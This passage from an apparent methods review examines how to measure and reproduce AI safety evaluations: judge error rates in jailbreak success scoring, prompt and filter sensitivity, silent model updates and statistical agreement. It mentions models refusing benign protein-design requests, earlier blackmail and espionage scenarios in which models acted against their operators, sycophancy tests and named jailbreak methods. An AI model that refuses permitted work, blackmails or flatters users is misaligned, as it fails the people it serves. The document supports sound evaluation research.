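| Harmful answers flagged | 90 | 135 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 135 | 17 |
| Observed rate | 22.5% | 15.2% |

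Model D is safer than model E, but the judge's results rank them the other way around. The judge's false-positive rate has a large effect because most of the answers are harmless, and even a modest error rate on them produces many false alarms. If a model never gives a harmful answer, its observed rate of harmful answers equals the judge's false-positive rate.

Two models with the same true rate of harmful answers can have different observed rates even when the same judge scores both and is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones for the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second.

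Differences like these are plausible because models write in different styles. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that two of their judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely as harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In their results, the choice of judge also changed which of two models had the higher attack success rate. With a rule-based judge, the rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas with a ChatGPT judge it was 64% and 36%.

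### Judges on the same answers

Three studies from 2026 tested how much the choice of judge matters on real answers. In October, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tried eight kinds of attack on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests per model, and scored the results in three ways. A keyword rule counted an answer as a success if it contained no listed refusal phrase, a trained classifier gave each answer a risk score, and a language model checked whether the answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

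The methods' results differed most for an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Across the 150 combinations of request and model, the keyword rule counted 144 successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the model judge 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two methods and last under the third. The researchers read one model's (Vicuna's) 50 answers to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer doesn't help with the request, but it contains no refusal phrase. The attack also produced four answers per request, and the keyword rule counted a success if any one of them lacked a refusal phrase.

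Despite these gaps, all three methods put the models in the same order. Averaged over the eight attacks, the results were:

| Model | Keyword rule | Classifier | Model judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports a similar pattern, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between judges whose absolute rates differed. The differences between models were large in Nguyen and colleagues' test, which makes their ranking less likely to change with the judge. No method in the table is always stricter than the others. The classifier gives a higher rate than the model judge for Llama 2 and a lower one for Vicuna, so no fixed factor would convert one set of rates into the other.

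Nguyen and colleagues also showed how judges and attempt counts interact. Llama 2 refused all 50 plain requests when they asked each one once. When they asked each one 100 times at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, at least one answer counted as a success for 100% of the requests under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model judge. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%. Some of the extra successes were incoherent text. More attempts give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will flag at least one of fifty harmless answers 39.5% of the time. A judge that is accurate enough for single answers may therefore be unusable when a paper counts a success if any of fifty answers is flagged.

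In another part of the study, the researchers changed how many answers two attacks could collect from Vicuna. At first, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request led one that uses a fictional frame by 64% to 32%. When each could collect at most five answers, the fictional frame led by 66% to 16%. This limit also reduced the number of separate searches the rewording attack could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Nobody labelled the answers independently, so the study can't establish which judge was right. The researchers also did not repeat the complete experiment to measure chance variation.

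A study from November, *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), did include human labels. It sent 520 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B under each of two attacks and had eight judges assess the same answers. The first author labelled all 1,040 answers from one attack and found 22 successes for Llama 2 (4.2%) and 26 for Llama 3 (5.0%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

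Two of the judges ordered the models in opposite ways. One was the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the other was OpenAI's moderation filter. The rates and error counts that Wan and colleagues report are enough to work out what each judge got wrong:

| Judge | Model | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
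| HarmBench classifier | Llama 2 | 17 of 22 | 6 of 498 | 4.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 3 | 10 of 26 | 0 of 494 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama 2 | 7 of 22 | 11 of 498 | 3.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama 3 | 6 of 26 | 34 of 494 | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer because it missed most of that model's harmful answers, nearly all of them responses to requests for fake news, fake reviews and other misinformation. The moderation filter made Llama 3 look more dangerous because it flagged 34 harmless answers, most of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier's 4.4% for Llama 2 is almost exactly the human figure, but only because five misses and six false alarms nearly cancelled out.

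The other six judges put the two models within a point of each other, as the human labels did, and only the moderation filter's gap remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. All eight judges also found the second attack much stronger than the first, by at least 58 points. The human labels came from one person, who required a plausible chance of real harm for fake news but only an attempt to comply for weapons. Under a different rule, some answers would have received different labels, and some of the judges' errors would have counted as correct.

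The cutoff for counting an answer as a success also matters. On a scale from 1 to 5, some papers count every score of 3 or higher, and others count only 5. With one judge's ratings, the first cutoff gave a success rate of 4.6% and the second gave 1.3%.

The most negative findings about judges come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), which compares four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under five attack methods, one of which just repeats the plain request. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people to label the other 4,272. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges often did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and about 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

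These figures apply only to answers that are difficult to judge. To save money, people labelled only the answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals. Suppose a judge correctly labels 900 obvious refusals out of 1,000 answers and labels the other 100 at random. It would be 95% accurate overall, but its labels would be almost useless for estimating how many attacks worked, since any successes are among the 100.

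The study also multiplied attack success rates by the share of flagged answers that people agreed were harmful. In one case, this correction gave the lowest rate to the attack with the highest reported rate, which samples a very large number of answers. The correction does not count harmful answers that the first judge missed, so the corrected rates may be too low.

Judges have done better in other tests. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best one splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. On a set that its developers had created, which included refusals, it was 92.3% accurate and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks. It also came first on another team's set, which contained no refusals. On that set, a simpler judge was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third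 of the answers it flagged were failed attacks.

The HarmBench classifier appears in all three human-labelled comparisons. It correctly judged 97% of Wan and colleagues' answers, 88% of the answers in Mu's first set and around half of the answers that *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives as examples. These figures reflect different labelling rules and very different mixtures of easy and hard answers. A judge's accuracy in one study may therefore be weak evidence about the rates in another paper that cites it.

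Disagreement between judges also varies with the type of attack. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) applied two judges to the same answers in Garak, a popular tool that scans models for vulnerabilities. The judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of answers in six categories. A team that reuses only part of an earlier test could therefore find that judges disagree much more or much less often than they did across the whole test.

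### Correcting for the judge

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For model D, this gives (22.5 − 15) / (90 − 15), or 10%. For model E, it gives (15.2 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 15%, so the two models are now in the correct order. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this method, which is named after Rogan and Gladen. They published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

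The correction works only if it uses the judge's error rates for the model being evaluated. Suppose the team had measured the judge on a mixture of answers from both models and found an average false-positive rate of 8.5%. The formula would then put model D at about 17% and model E at about 8%. The models would still be in the wrong order, and the gap between them would have grown from 7 points to 9.

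Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judge models rated it about 12 points less accurate. Both judges were much less reliable on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, and they understated Gemma's accuracy and overstated Qwen's. Applying the same correction to both models widened the false gap to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. A method that used human-checked answers from each model separately got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at around 14 points. These were capability questions, but the same arithmetic applies to safety rates.

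The labelled answers also have to resemble the rest. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that judge models tended to call safe answers unsafe. Across the benchmark, which the industry consortium MLCommons publishes, 18.65% of answers were rated unsafe under attack. Suppose a team wanted to correct that figure, but had checked the judges only on unusually difficult answers and found a false-positive rate of 38% and a true-positive rate of 84% (both invented). If those error rates applied to all the answers, the judges would flag at least 38% of them, about twice the reported rate. The formula would give an impossible true rate of about −42%, so the team would have to measure the error rates again on more typical answers.

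Most teams will find it most practical to hand-label a random sample of each model's answers, without showing the labellers the judge's verdicts. This is hardest for the safest models. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful, a sample of 200 will contain about ten harmful ones, too few to estimate the judge's true-positive rate well. Labelling extra answers that the judge flagged helps to measure false alarms, but finding the harmful answers it missed requires reading many harmless ones.

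### What a paper must state before others can use its rates

Few papers give enough detail to establish what their rates measure. Of the 76 papers on attacks against language models that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found papers that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests from larger collections, often with little or no record of how the requests were chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined the attack success rate ambiguously and left its calculation out of their published code.

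Nguyen and colleagues list the records that someone would need to repeat a study like theirs, and Fiedler does the same for studies that rely on judge models. For a paper whose rates are to serve as reference results, the essential items are:

- the success criteria in words, including whether a useless or incorrect attempt to comply counts as harmful, and the cutoff if the judge gives a score;
- the requests or their identifiers, how the researchers selected them, and how they weighted the categories in the average;
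- the number of attempts per request, the rule for combining them, and whether the attack could learn from earlier answers or stop early;
- the model's version and settings, which can move a rate by themselves;
- the judge's version and instructions, with its true-positive and false-positive rates for each model and the number of labelled answers behind them;
- the number of successes and the total, preferably with the verdict on every request.

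A usable statement can be short, as in this invented example: "We drew 300 requests at random from the fraud and weapons categories and sent each one to Model C once, at temperature 1 with no system prompt. Model C gave usable help with 183 of them (61%). We labelled 150 of the answers by hand, and the judge flagged 84 of the 90 harmful answers and 3 of the 60 harmless ones." If the statement came with the requests and the judge's instructions, another team could reproduce the measurement or explain exactly how its own differs.

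Some gaps in a paper are more serious than others. If the judge's error rates are missing but the answers are public, a new team can estimate them by labeling a sample itself. If the paper doesn't state the number of attempts or what counted as success, the team should ask the researchers before running anything, because a model with a rate of 2% on one attempt could have a published rate of 64% if one success in many attempts was enough.

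## How far can settings and model changes move a result?

Two studies can use the same requests, count attempts the same way and agree on what is harmful, yet report very different rates because they ran the models under different settings. A model may also have changed since the earlier study but kept the same name.

### Three models under 612 combinations

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured how much settings matter for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5. They used five benchmarks related to safety, with about 295 items each, and kept the items fixed while they varied four things:

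- the prompt template, which was a bare question, a question addressed to a "careful and honest assistant", a detailed multiple-choice instruction, or a request to reason step by step;
- the randomness of the answers, with a temperature of 0, 0.3 or 0.7;
- the number of worked examples before the question (none, three or five);
- the scoring, in which software either extracted an answer from the model's written reply or compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers.

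Temperature does not affect the probability method, so each model had 48 usable combinations of settings (36 with written replies and 12 with probabilities) on four of the five benchmarks. The fifth, CrowS-Pairs, allows only the probability method, so each model had 12 combinations there. The three models therefore produced 612 scores in total.

Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%. Changing only the scoring method moved it by up to 46.8 percentage points. If a regulator required a score of at least 50% on this test, Mistral would pass under 24 of the 48 combinations of settings.

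Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether settings can reverse a comparison between two models. For each pair, they counted how many combinations of settings put each model ahead. The flip rate is the smaller count divided by the total number of combinations. It is 0 if no combination reverses the result and 0.5 if the combinations are evenly split.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Largest flip rate for any pair | Orders of the three models that occurred (of 6) |
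| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | 0.479 (23 of 48) | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers | 0.438 (21 of 48) | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognising implicit hate speech | 0.354 (17 of 48) | 5 |
| XSTest | Needless refusal of safe requests | 0.292 (14 of 48) | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotypes | 0.250 (3 of 12) | 3 |

XSTest has one of the lower flip rates, but it is the only benchmark on which all six possible orders occurred. Both can be true because the flip rate depends on how many settings reverse a pair, while an order counts even if only one setting produced it. In a made-up example, 43 of 48 settings rank three models A, B, C, and each of the other five orders occurs once. Each pair is then reversed in only three settings, for a flip rate of 0.06, even though all six orders occur. If half the settings gave A, B, C and the other half B, A, C, the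 flip rate would be 0.5 with only two orders.

An evaluator could therefore have found a setting that produced any ranking they wanted on XSTest, though the setting might have had to be unusual. One of the six rankings appeared only at a temperature of 0.7, which Li and colleagues treat as a stress test because none of these benchmarks uses it as standard. When that temperature and the step-by-step template were both excluded, XSTest still produced five rankings, and the largest flip rate on TruthfulQA was 0.407.

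These figures exaggerate the problem in two ways. A lead of one item in 295 counts the same as a lead of 100, so some reversals are between models that were practically tied. The combinations also mix two scoring methods that measure somewhat different things. Using only written replies lowers TruthfulQA's largest flip rate to 0.361, and using only probabilities lowers it to zero, because all 12 probability settings ranked the models in the same order.

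The settings also interact. In the scores based on written replies, 41% to 54% of the variation came from combinations of factors, for example a template that helped one model and hurt another. A team that changes one setting at a time and sees little effect on the result could still see a large effect when it changes two together.

A bug can change a result as much as any setting, as Li and colleagues found in their own code. When a prompt with worked examples was too long, an earlier version cut off the end, which contained the question. Fixing this and seven other faults changed the average score by less than 2 points, whether the prompts had zero, three or five examples, but it moved one individual score by 51 points. Comparing only the averages would have given little hint of that change.

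### The same test in three harnesses

In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 7B in three widely used harnesses with nominally identical settings (temperature 0, no worked examples and 300 items). On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0% in EleutherAI's harness, 61.7% in Stanford's HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a spread of 21.7 points. On BBQ, which only two of the harnesses included, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a gap of 22.7 points.

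Li and colleagues do not attribute the 22-point difference to the choice of software alone. On TruthfulQA, EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the full answers. HELM joined the question to each possible answer and ranked the resulting texts. Inspect listed the answers as options and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. The three harnesses also formatted the conversation differently and drew their 300 items separately, so the items may have differed. To isolate the effect of the software, someone would have to edit the task in each harness so that all three scored the same thing.

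A description such as "TruthfulQA, temperature 0, no examples" can fit more than one test. A team checking its own test also needs the name and version of the harness and preferably the task file, which contains the prompt and the scoring rule.

### How far these results reach

The three models are small and much weaker than current frontier models. The main experiment used compressed versions, with weights stored at about 4 bits each, so that they would run on consumer hardware. Li and colleagues remeasured 54 of the scores at higher precision. The typical change was 1.7 points, and the largest was 20.7, for Yi on XSTest. But the order of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons.

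They also tested larger versions of two of the models under four of the settings. On XSTest, the range of scores shrank from 35 points to 7 for Qwen and from 14 to 2 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, the range grew from 49 points to 63 for Qwen and from 22 to 28 for Yi. Larger models may therefore have more stable scores on some safety tests but not on others.

Li and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, long conversations or agents. Agent tests have additional settings, such as the tools and the number of steps allowed, so there is little reason to assume their results are more stable. Li and colleagues also chose the settings by hand, so a flip rate of 0.479 doesn't mean that 48% of published comparisons would reverse.

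### Sensitivity to the system prompt differs by model

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) includes much stronger models. It sent 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests come in sets of three that share a task but differ in target: a human protein with no known security concern (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), or a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms (dual-use). Under one neutral system prompt, the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

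The researchers then sent 36 of the requests to five of the models under four other system prompts, five times each. These are the refusal rates on those 36 requests:

| Model | Neutral prompt (main study) | No system prompt | Model told to act as a careful researcher | User described as a credentialed researcher | "When in doubt, refuse" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
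| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

Across the four new prompts, the refusal rates of Anthropic's two models moved by at most 6.7 points, while the other three models' rates moved by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Most of this difference comes from the last prompt, which tells the model to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents. Under the other three new prompts, Mistral Large 3 and Nova Pro refused nothing, so their rates were steadier than those of Anthropic's models.

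Anthropic's small overall range also masks a larger change on benign requests. Both Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use request under every prompt, so only the benign third of the requests could change their overall rates. Sonnet's refusal rate on benign requests rose from 41.7% to 61.7%, which raised its overall rate by only 6.7 points. Sonnet refused most often when the prompt vouched for the user as a credentialed researcher, though someone writing such a prompt would probably want fewer refusals.

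Sonnet's overall refusal rate depended about as much on the choice of requests as on the choice of prompt. Under the neutral prompt, Sonnet refused 74.6% of all 141 requests but 80.6% of the 36 in this comparison.

Opus 4.7 ranked first under all four prompts, but Nova Pro overtook Sonnet under the strictest one. This contradicts Weidener and colleagues' statement that the ranking of providers was the same under every prompt. DeepSeek R1's figures are also unreliable, because one of the substitute judges often failed on long answers. If those failures count as refusals, R1 refused more often without a system prompt than with the strictest one, the reverse of what the table shows.

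A team whose system prompt differs from the original could miss Nova Pro's published rate by more than 80 points and still match Opus 4.7's almost exactly. Matching the published rate on a model that is insensitive to the prompt is therefore little evidence that the team has reproduced the prompt. The team would learn more by including at least one model whose rate is known to depend on the prompt.

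### Filters in front of the model

One possible reason the Claude models were stable is that the models themselves produced few of the refusals. In the comparison of system prompts, most refusals were markers that the hosted service had filtered the content, with no answer from the model. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the rates to the whole access path, which is the model and any filters between it and the customer.

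They also point out that 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models in the main study have the same recorded reason, "safety policy". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they assigned that reason automatically to filtered answers. Sonnet's refusals of benign requests also rose and fell with the system prompt, which a filter that ignores the prompt can't explain. Either the model reacted to the prompt or the filter took it into account.

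A filter changes what an attack success rate measures. Suppose a filter blocks 60% of harmful requests, and the model complies with 20% of those that get through (the numbers are invented). The attack success rate is 20% of 40%, or 8%. If another host serves the same model without the filter, the rate is 20%, assuming the model is equally likely to comply with the requests the filter would have blocked. Both figures are correct, but 8% is the risk from the filtered service, while 20% is closer to the model's own tendency to comply.

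The filter also shrinks the effect of other settings. If a permissive system prompt raised the model's compliance rate from 20% to 40% without the filter, the rise with the filter would be only 8 points. The prompt could therefore seem unimportant in a study of the filtered service but have a large effect in a study of the model alone. The company could also adjust the filter at any time without changing the model's name or version.

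### Models that change under the same name

A new version of a model may behave almost exactly like the last one or very differently. Weidener and colleagues tested three versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 requests. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused 75.0%. Six of about 700 paired answers changed between those two versions, three in each direction. Opus 4.7 refused 90.9%, and the refusal rate for benign requests rose from 33.3% to 76.6%.

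Companies can update a hosted model without renaming it, sometimes to patch it against a published attack. After such a patch, a later team that runs the attack correctly would find a much lower success rate than the original paper reported, with no new version number to show that the old rate may no longer apply.

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) may have encountered an unannounced model update while studying a system prompt that makes models reason about moral dilemmas as a story. Under ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 14.6% of GPT-5.4 nano's answers mentioned at most one affected party and 50.0% expressed no uncertainty. When they sent the same prompt to the same hosted deployment one day later, both rates were zero.

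They favor the explanation that the host had updated the model, but they also mention chance, since the second run covered a smaller subset of about 40 answers. If half of all answers still had the flaw, 40 in a row without it would be practically impossible, but the scenarios in the subset may have been easier. The earlier figures are also uncertain. The paper's main results give this model reductions of 30 and 72 points under the new prompt, so its original rates must have been at least that high. If the host did update the model, nobody can now query the old deployment to check.

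Hosts also withdraw models. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested how consistently models extract the structure of a prompt. This is not a safety question, but the study depended on hosted models, as many safety evaluations do. Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When Sarkar queried the same hosting service again on 17 August, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were gone, including four of the eight in its main results.

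One service's retirement schedule is weak evidence of how quickly models disappear elsewhere. The models in the main results were also open, so another team might still be able to get the weights and run them. But its copy could differ from the hosted one in compression or software, and Sarkar could not verify exactly which weights the service had been using. Once a closed model is withdrawn, outsiders usually can't repeat the measurement at all.

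Withdrawing a model can also leave an old error unexplained. Sarkar had concluded in an earlier version of the study that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected that the error came from the study's software, which stopped waiting for a response after 60 seconds, too soon for some models that reason at length before answering. By then the models were no longer available, so Sarkar retracted the claim without being able to confirm the cause.

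In a follow-up test of 11 models that were still available, eight failed to return a usable answer when Sarkar capped the output at 1,500 tokens (the small chunks of text that models produce). All eight succeeded with a cap of 8,000. A limit that suited earlier models can therefore make newer models that do more reasoning look incapable or, in a safety test, safe.

### Scenarios that stop working

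A test can stop being useful even when the models are available and the settings match. Cooper and Velásquez tested whether their story prompt reduces harmful actions by AI agents. They reused the published structure, tools and background of two scenarios from Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, one about blackmail and one about corporate espionage. They ran four models three times on each scenario, both with their prompt and with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

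None of the 48 runs contained a harmful action, so there was nothing for the new prompt to reduce. Before the test, Cooper and Velásquez had written that this outcome would mean the scenarios could not measure the prompt's effect, and would not be evidence that the prompt fails. This was a sensible precaution, because a null result is easy to overinterpret afterwards.

They suggest that companies have had time to train their models against scenarios that have been public for so long. Anthropic's own later results would also predict a rate of zero for two of the four models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the re-run included none of the models that had originally blackmailed, so it can't rule out that some detail of the new set-up made blackmail less likely. It also used only three runs per condition. A model that blackmails half the time would produce no blackmail in three runs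 one time in eight, although several such models would be much less likely to all do so.

The choice of statistic would also have mattered here. In the blackmail scenario, ordinary reasoning mostly led to clear refusals. With the story prompt, all 12 runs hit the output limit before the model finished its answer, but according to Cooper and Velásquez, the model was rejecting the blackmail in every one. Researchers who reported only the rate of clear refusals would have seen it fall to zero and might have concluded that the prompt made the models more dangerous.

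Other tests in the same paper had the same problem. On SycophancyEval, which tests whether models flatter users or give in to them, 22 of the 24 combinations of model, prompt and question type had a rate of zero. Cooper and Velásquez then used a newer benchmark, ELEPHANT, which looks for subtler forms of flattery and on which the models still had room to improve. A team in this position can use an old test that has a published reference result or a new one that can still detect differences. Running both is best if resources allow, with the old test used only to check the set-up.

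### Which differences a new study can remove

The team controls most of the settings, including the prompt template, system prompt, temperature, number of worked examples, output limit and scoring method. For the check, it should copy the earlier study's settings, even if it plans to use others in its main experiment. The safest way to do this is to run the original code, which sets many of them, including some the paper may not mention. If neither the paper nor the code specifies a setting, the team can try several plausible values and report the full range of results.

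A rerun of the old test can separate changes in the model from differences between pipelines. In this invented example, a paper reported that a hosted model complied with 20% of harmful requests, and a new test finds 26%:

| Measurement (invented) | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Old test, published last year | 20% |
| Old test, same settings, run today | 12% |
| New test, run today | 26% |

The gap between the two tests is only 6 points because two larger differences, in opposite directions, partly cancelled out. The rerun differs from last year's result by 8 points, probably because the model or its filter has changed, and the two tests differ by 14 points on today's model. Chance could account for some of each gap, so the rerun needs enough items to measure differences of this size.

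This only works while the model is still available, so it makes sense to include at least one open model whose weights the team has saved. No company can update or withdraw that copy. If the open model's rate matches its reference result and the hosted models' rates don't, a change at the hosts is the more likely explanation, though the team should still check for faults that affect only the hosted models, such as a time limit.

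The team can avoid a filter by running open models on its own hardware, but with a closed model it usually has to accept the company's setup. It can still count blocked requests separately and report two rates, one for all requests and one for those that reached the model. The count may miss some blocked requests, since some filters could return an ordinary-looking refusal instead of marking the request as blocked.

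The team cannot control silent updates, withdrawals or training against published scenarios. It can only help later readers recognise them, above all by dating every run and keeping the raw answers. Because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, several analyses could be redone after half of the models in the main results were no longer available. When a test's baseline has fallen to zero, the most useful addition is a model that still shows the behaviour. If the test detects the behaviour in that model, the zeros elsewhere are more likely to reflect how the other models behave than a fault in the test.

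## How close must two rates be to count as agreeing?

Even if a team copies every setting of an earlier study and the model hasn't changed, the two rates will rarely be identical, because chance affects both. To judge whether they agree, the team needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce and how large a gap would matter for its purposes. The rule for ports in Inspect Evals can be read as a fixed limit of 5 points, which takes neither into account.

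### How large a gap chance produces

The standard error of a rate is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. If a study draws n items independently and a share p of them show the behaviour, then:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 50% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 95% of such studies will measure a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, here between 40% and 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

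The gap between two studies is noisier than either rate, because both can miss. Abbas and colleagues give the usual formula for results that don't share items:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If two studies each test 100 items and both have a true rate of 50%, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. A 10-point gap would therefore be unremarkable.

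If both studies ran the same items and the earlier one published its verdict on each, the team can estimate the difference between the rates much more precisely. It calculates the difference on each item, then divides the standard deviation of those differences by √n to get the standard error. Abbas and colleagues use this paired method to compare two models, but it works equally well for two pipelines. Suppose an old and a new pipeline disagree on 20 of 300 requests, with 14 changing from safe to harmful and 6 from harmful to safe (invented numbers). The rate rises by 2.7 points, with a standard error of 1.5. If the rates are around 30%, the unpaired formula would give a standard error of 3.8, because it is meant for studies that drew different requests.

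The simple formula fails for very low rates. GPT-4o's 0% in the blackmail port came from ten runs, and the formula gives it a standard error of zero. But a model with a true rate of 26% would still produce no blackmail in ten runs about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, zero cases in n items are compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3/n, as long as n is at least about 30.

### The error rates of a 5-point limit

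The formulas make it possible to calculate how often a 5-point limit gives the right answer. The true rates in this table are invented, and both studies have the same number of items:

| Items in each study | Both true rates 50% | True rates 50% and 60% | Both true rates 5% | True rates 5% and 9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 56% pass | 25% pass | 93% pass | 66% pass |
| 300 | 79% pass | 12% pass | over 99% pass | 71% pass |
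| 1,000 | 98% pass | 1% pass | over 99% pass | 82% pass |

Suppose two rates count as agreeing if they differ by no more than 5 percentage points. With 100 items in each study and a true rate of 50%, two identical pipelines fail this check 44% of the time. (The normal approximation gives 48% because it ignores that rates can only change by whole items.) A pipeline whose true rate is off by 10 points passes a quarter of the time. Identical pipelines fail about 5% of the time with roughly 770 items in each study, and about 2.5% of the time with 1,000.

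Testing more items doesn't help in the last column. The new pipeline finds nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the old one, but the true gap is only 4 points, which is within the 5-point limit, so larger studies pass the new pipeline more reliably. Reading "5%" as a share of the reference result doesn't solve this, because for rare behaviours almost no result except an identical count would pass.

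### Four standards applied to one pair of results

Other sciences have developed many alternatives to a fixed limit. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) found 50 ways to measure whether results hold up and concluded that each addresses a different question. The choice of measure can decide whether a repeated study counts as successful. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated studies behind 274 published claims, and the share that counted as successful ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen methods of judging success.

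Four of these standards are easy to apply to safety rates. In the invented case at the start, model B gave harmful answers to 22% of requests in the earlier report and 30% in the new test. If each figure comes from 300 requests, the counts are 66 and 90 harmful answers.

The most common check, whether the two 95% intervals overlap, is too lenient. The intervals here pass it, since one runs from 17.3% to 26.7% and the other from 24.8% to 35.2%. The check adds the two margins of error together, as if both estimates were likely to be far off in opposite directions. The intervals would separate only at a gap of about 9.9 points, although chance produces a gap above 7.0 points only about one time in twenty.

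Some researchers instead check whether one study's rate falls inside the other's interval. This is too strict because it treats the first rate as exact. Two identical pipelines with the same number of items would fail the check about one time in six.

A prediction interval corrects both mistakes. It gives the range in which a new result should fall if only chance separates the studies, and it uses both sample sizes. For rates, an approximate version is:

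old rate ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n_old + 1/n_new)), where p is the old rate

For model B, the 95% prediction interval is 15.4% to 28.6%, so the new rate of 30% falls outside it. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* explains that a result outside this interval differs significantly from the original at the 5% level.

Leek, Patil and Peng (2015), in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, applied this standard to a large project that had repeated 100 psychology studies. News reports had focused on the finding that only 36% replicated, meaning that both the original and the repeat were statistically significant. Leek and colleagues found that 77% of the new effects were inside or above the prediction interval. They also simulated 100 flawless versions of the project, in which every original effect was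 real and exactly as large as reported. Even then, the share of significant results varied from 66% to 89%. But chance didn't explain everything, since about 23% of the project's actual new effects fell below the interval, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone.

The weakness of prediction intervals is that a poor original study makes them very wide. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* notes the irony that more uncertain findings are harder to contradict. If an earlier paper had found 4 harmful answers to 20 requests, a new test with 300 requests would count as agreeing at any rate from about 2% to 38%. The published version of Leek and colleagues' paper, *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (2016), adds that such agreement may reveal little about the size of the true effect.

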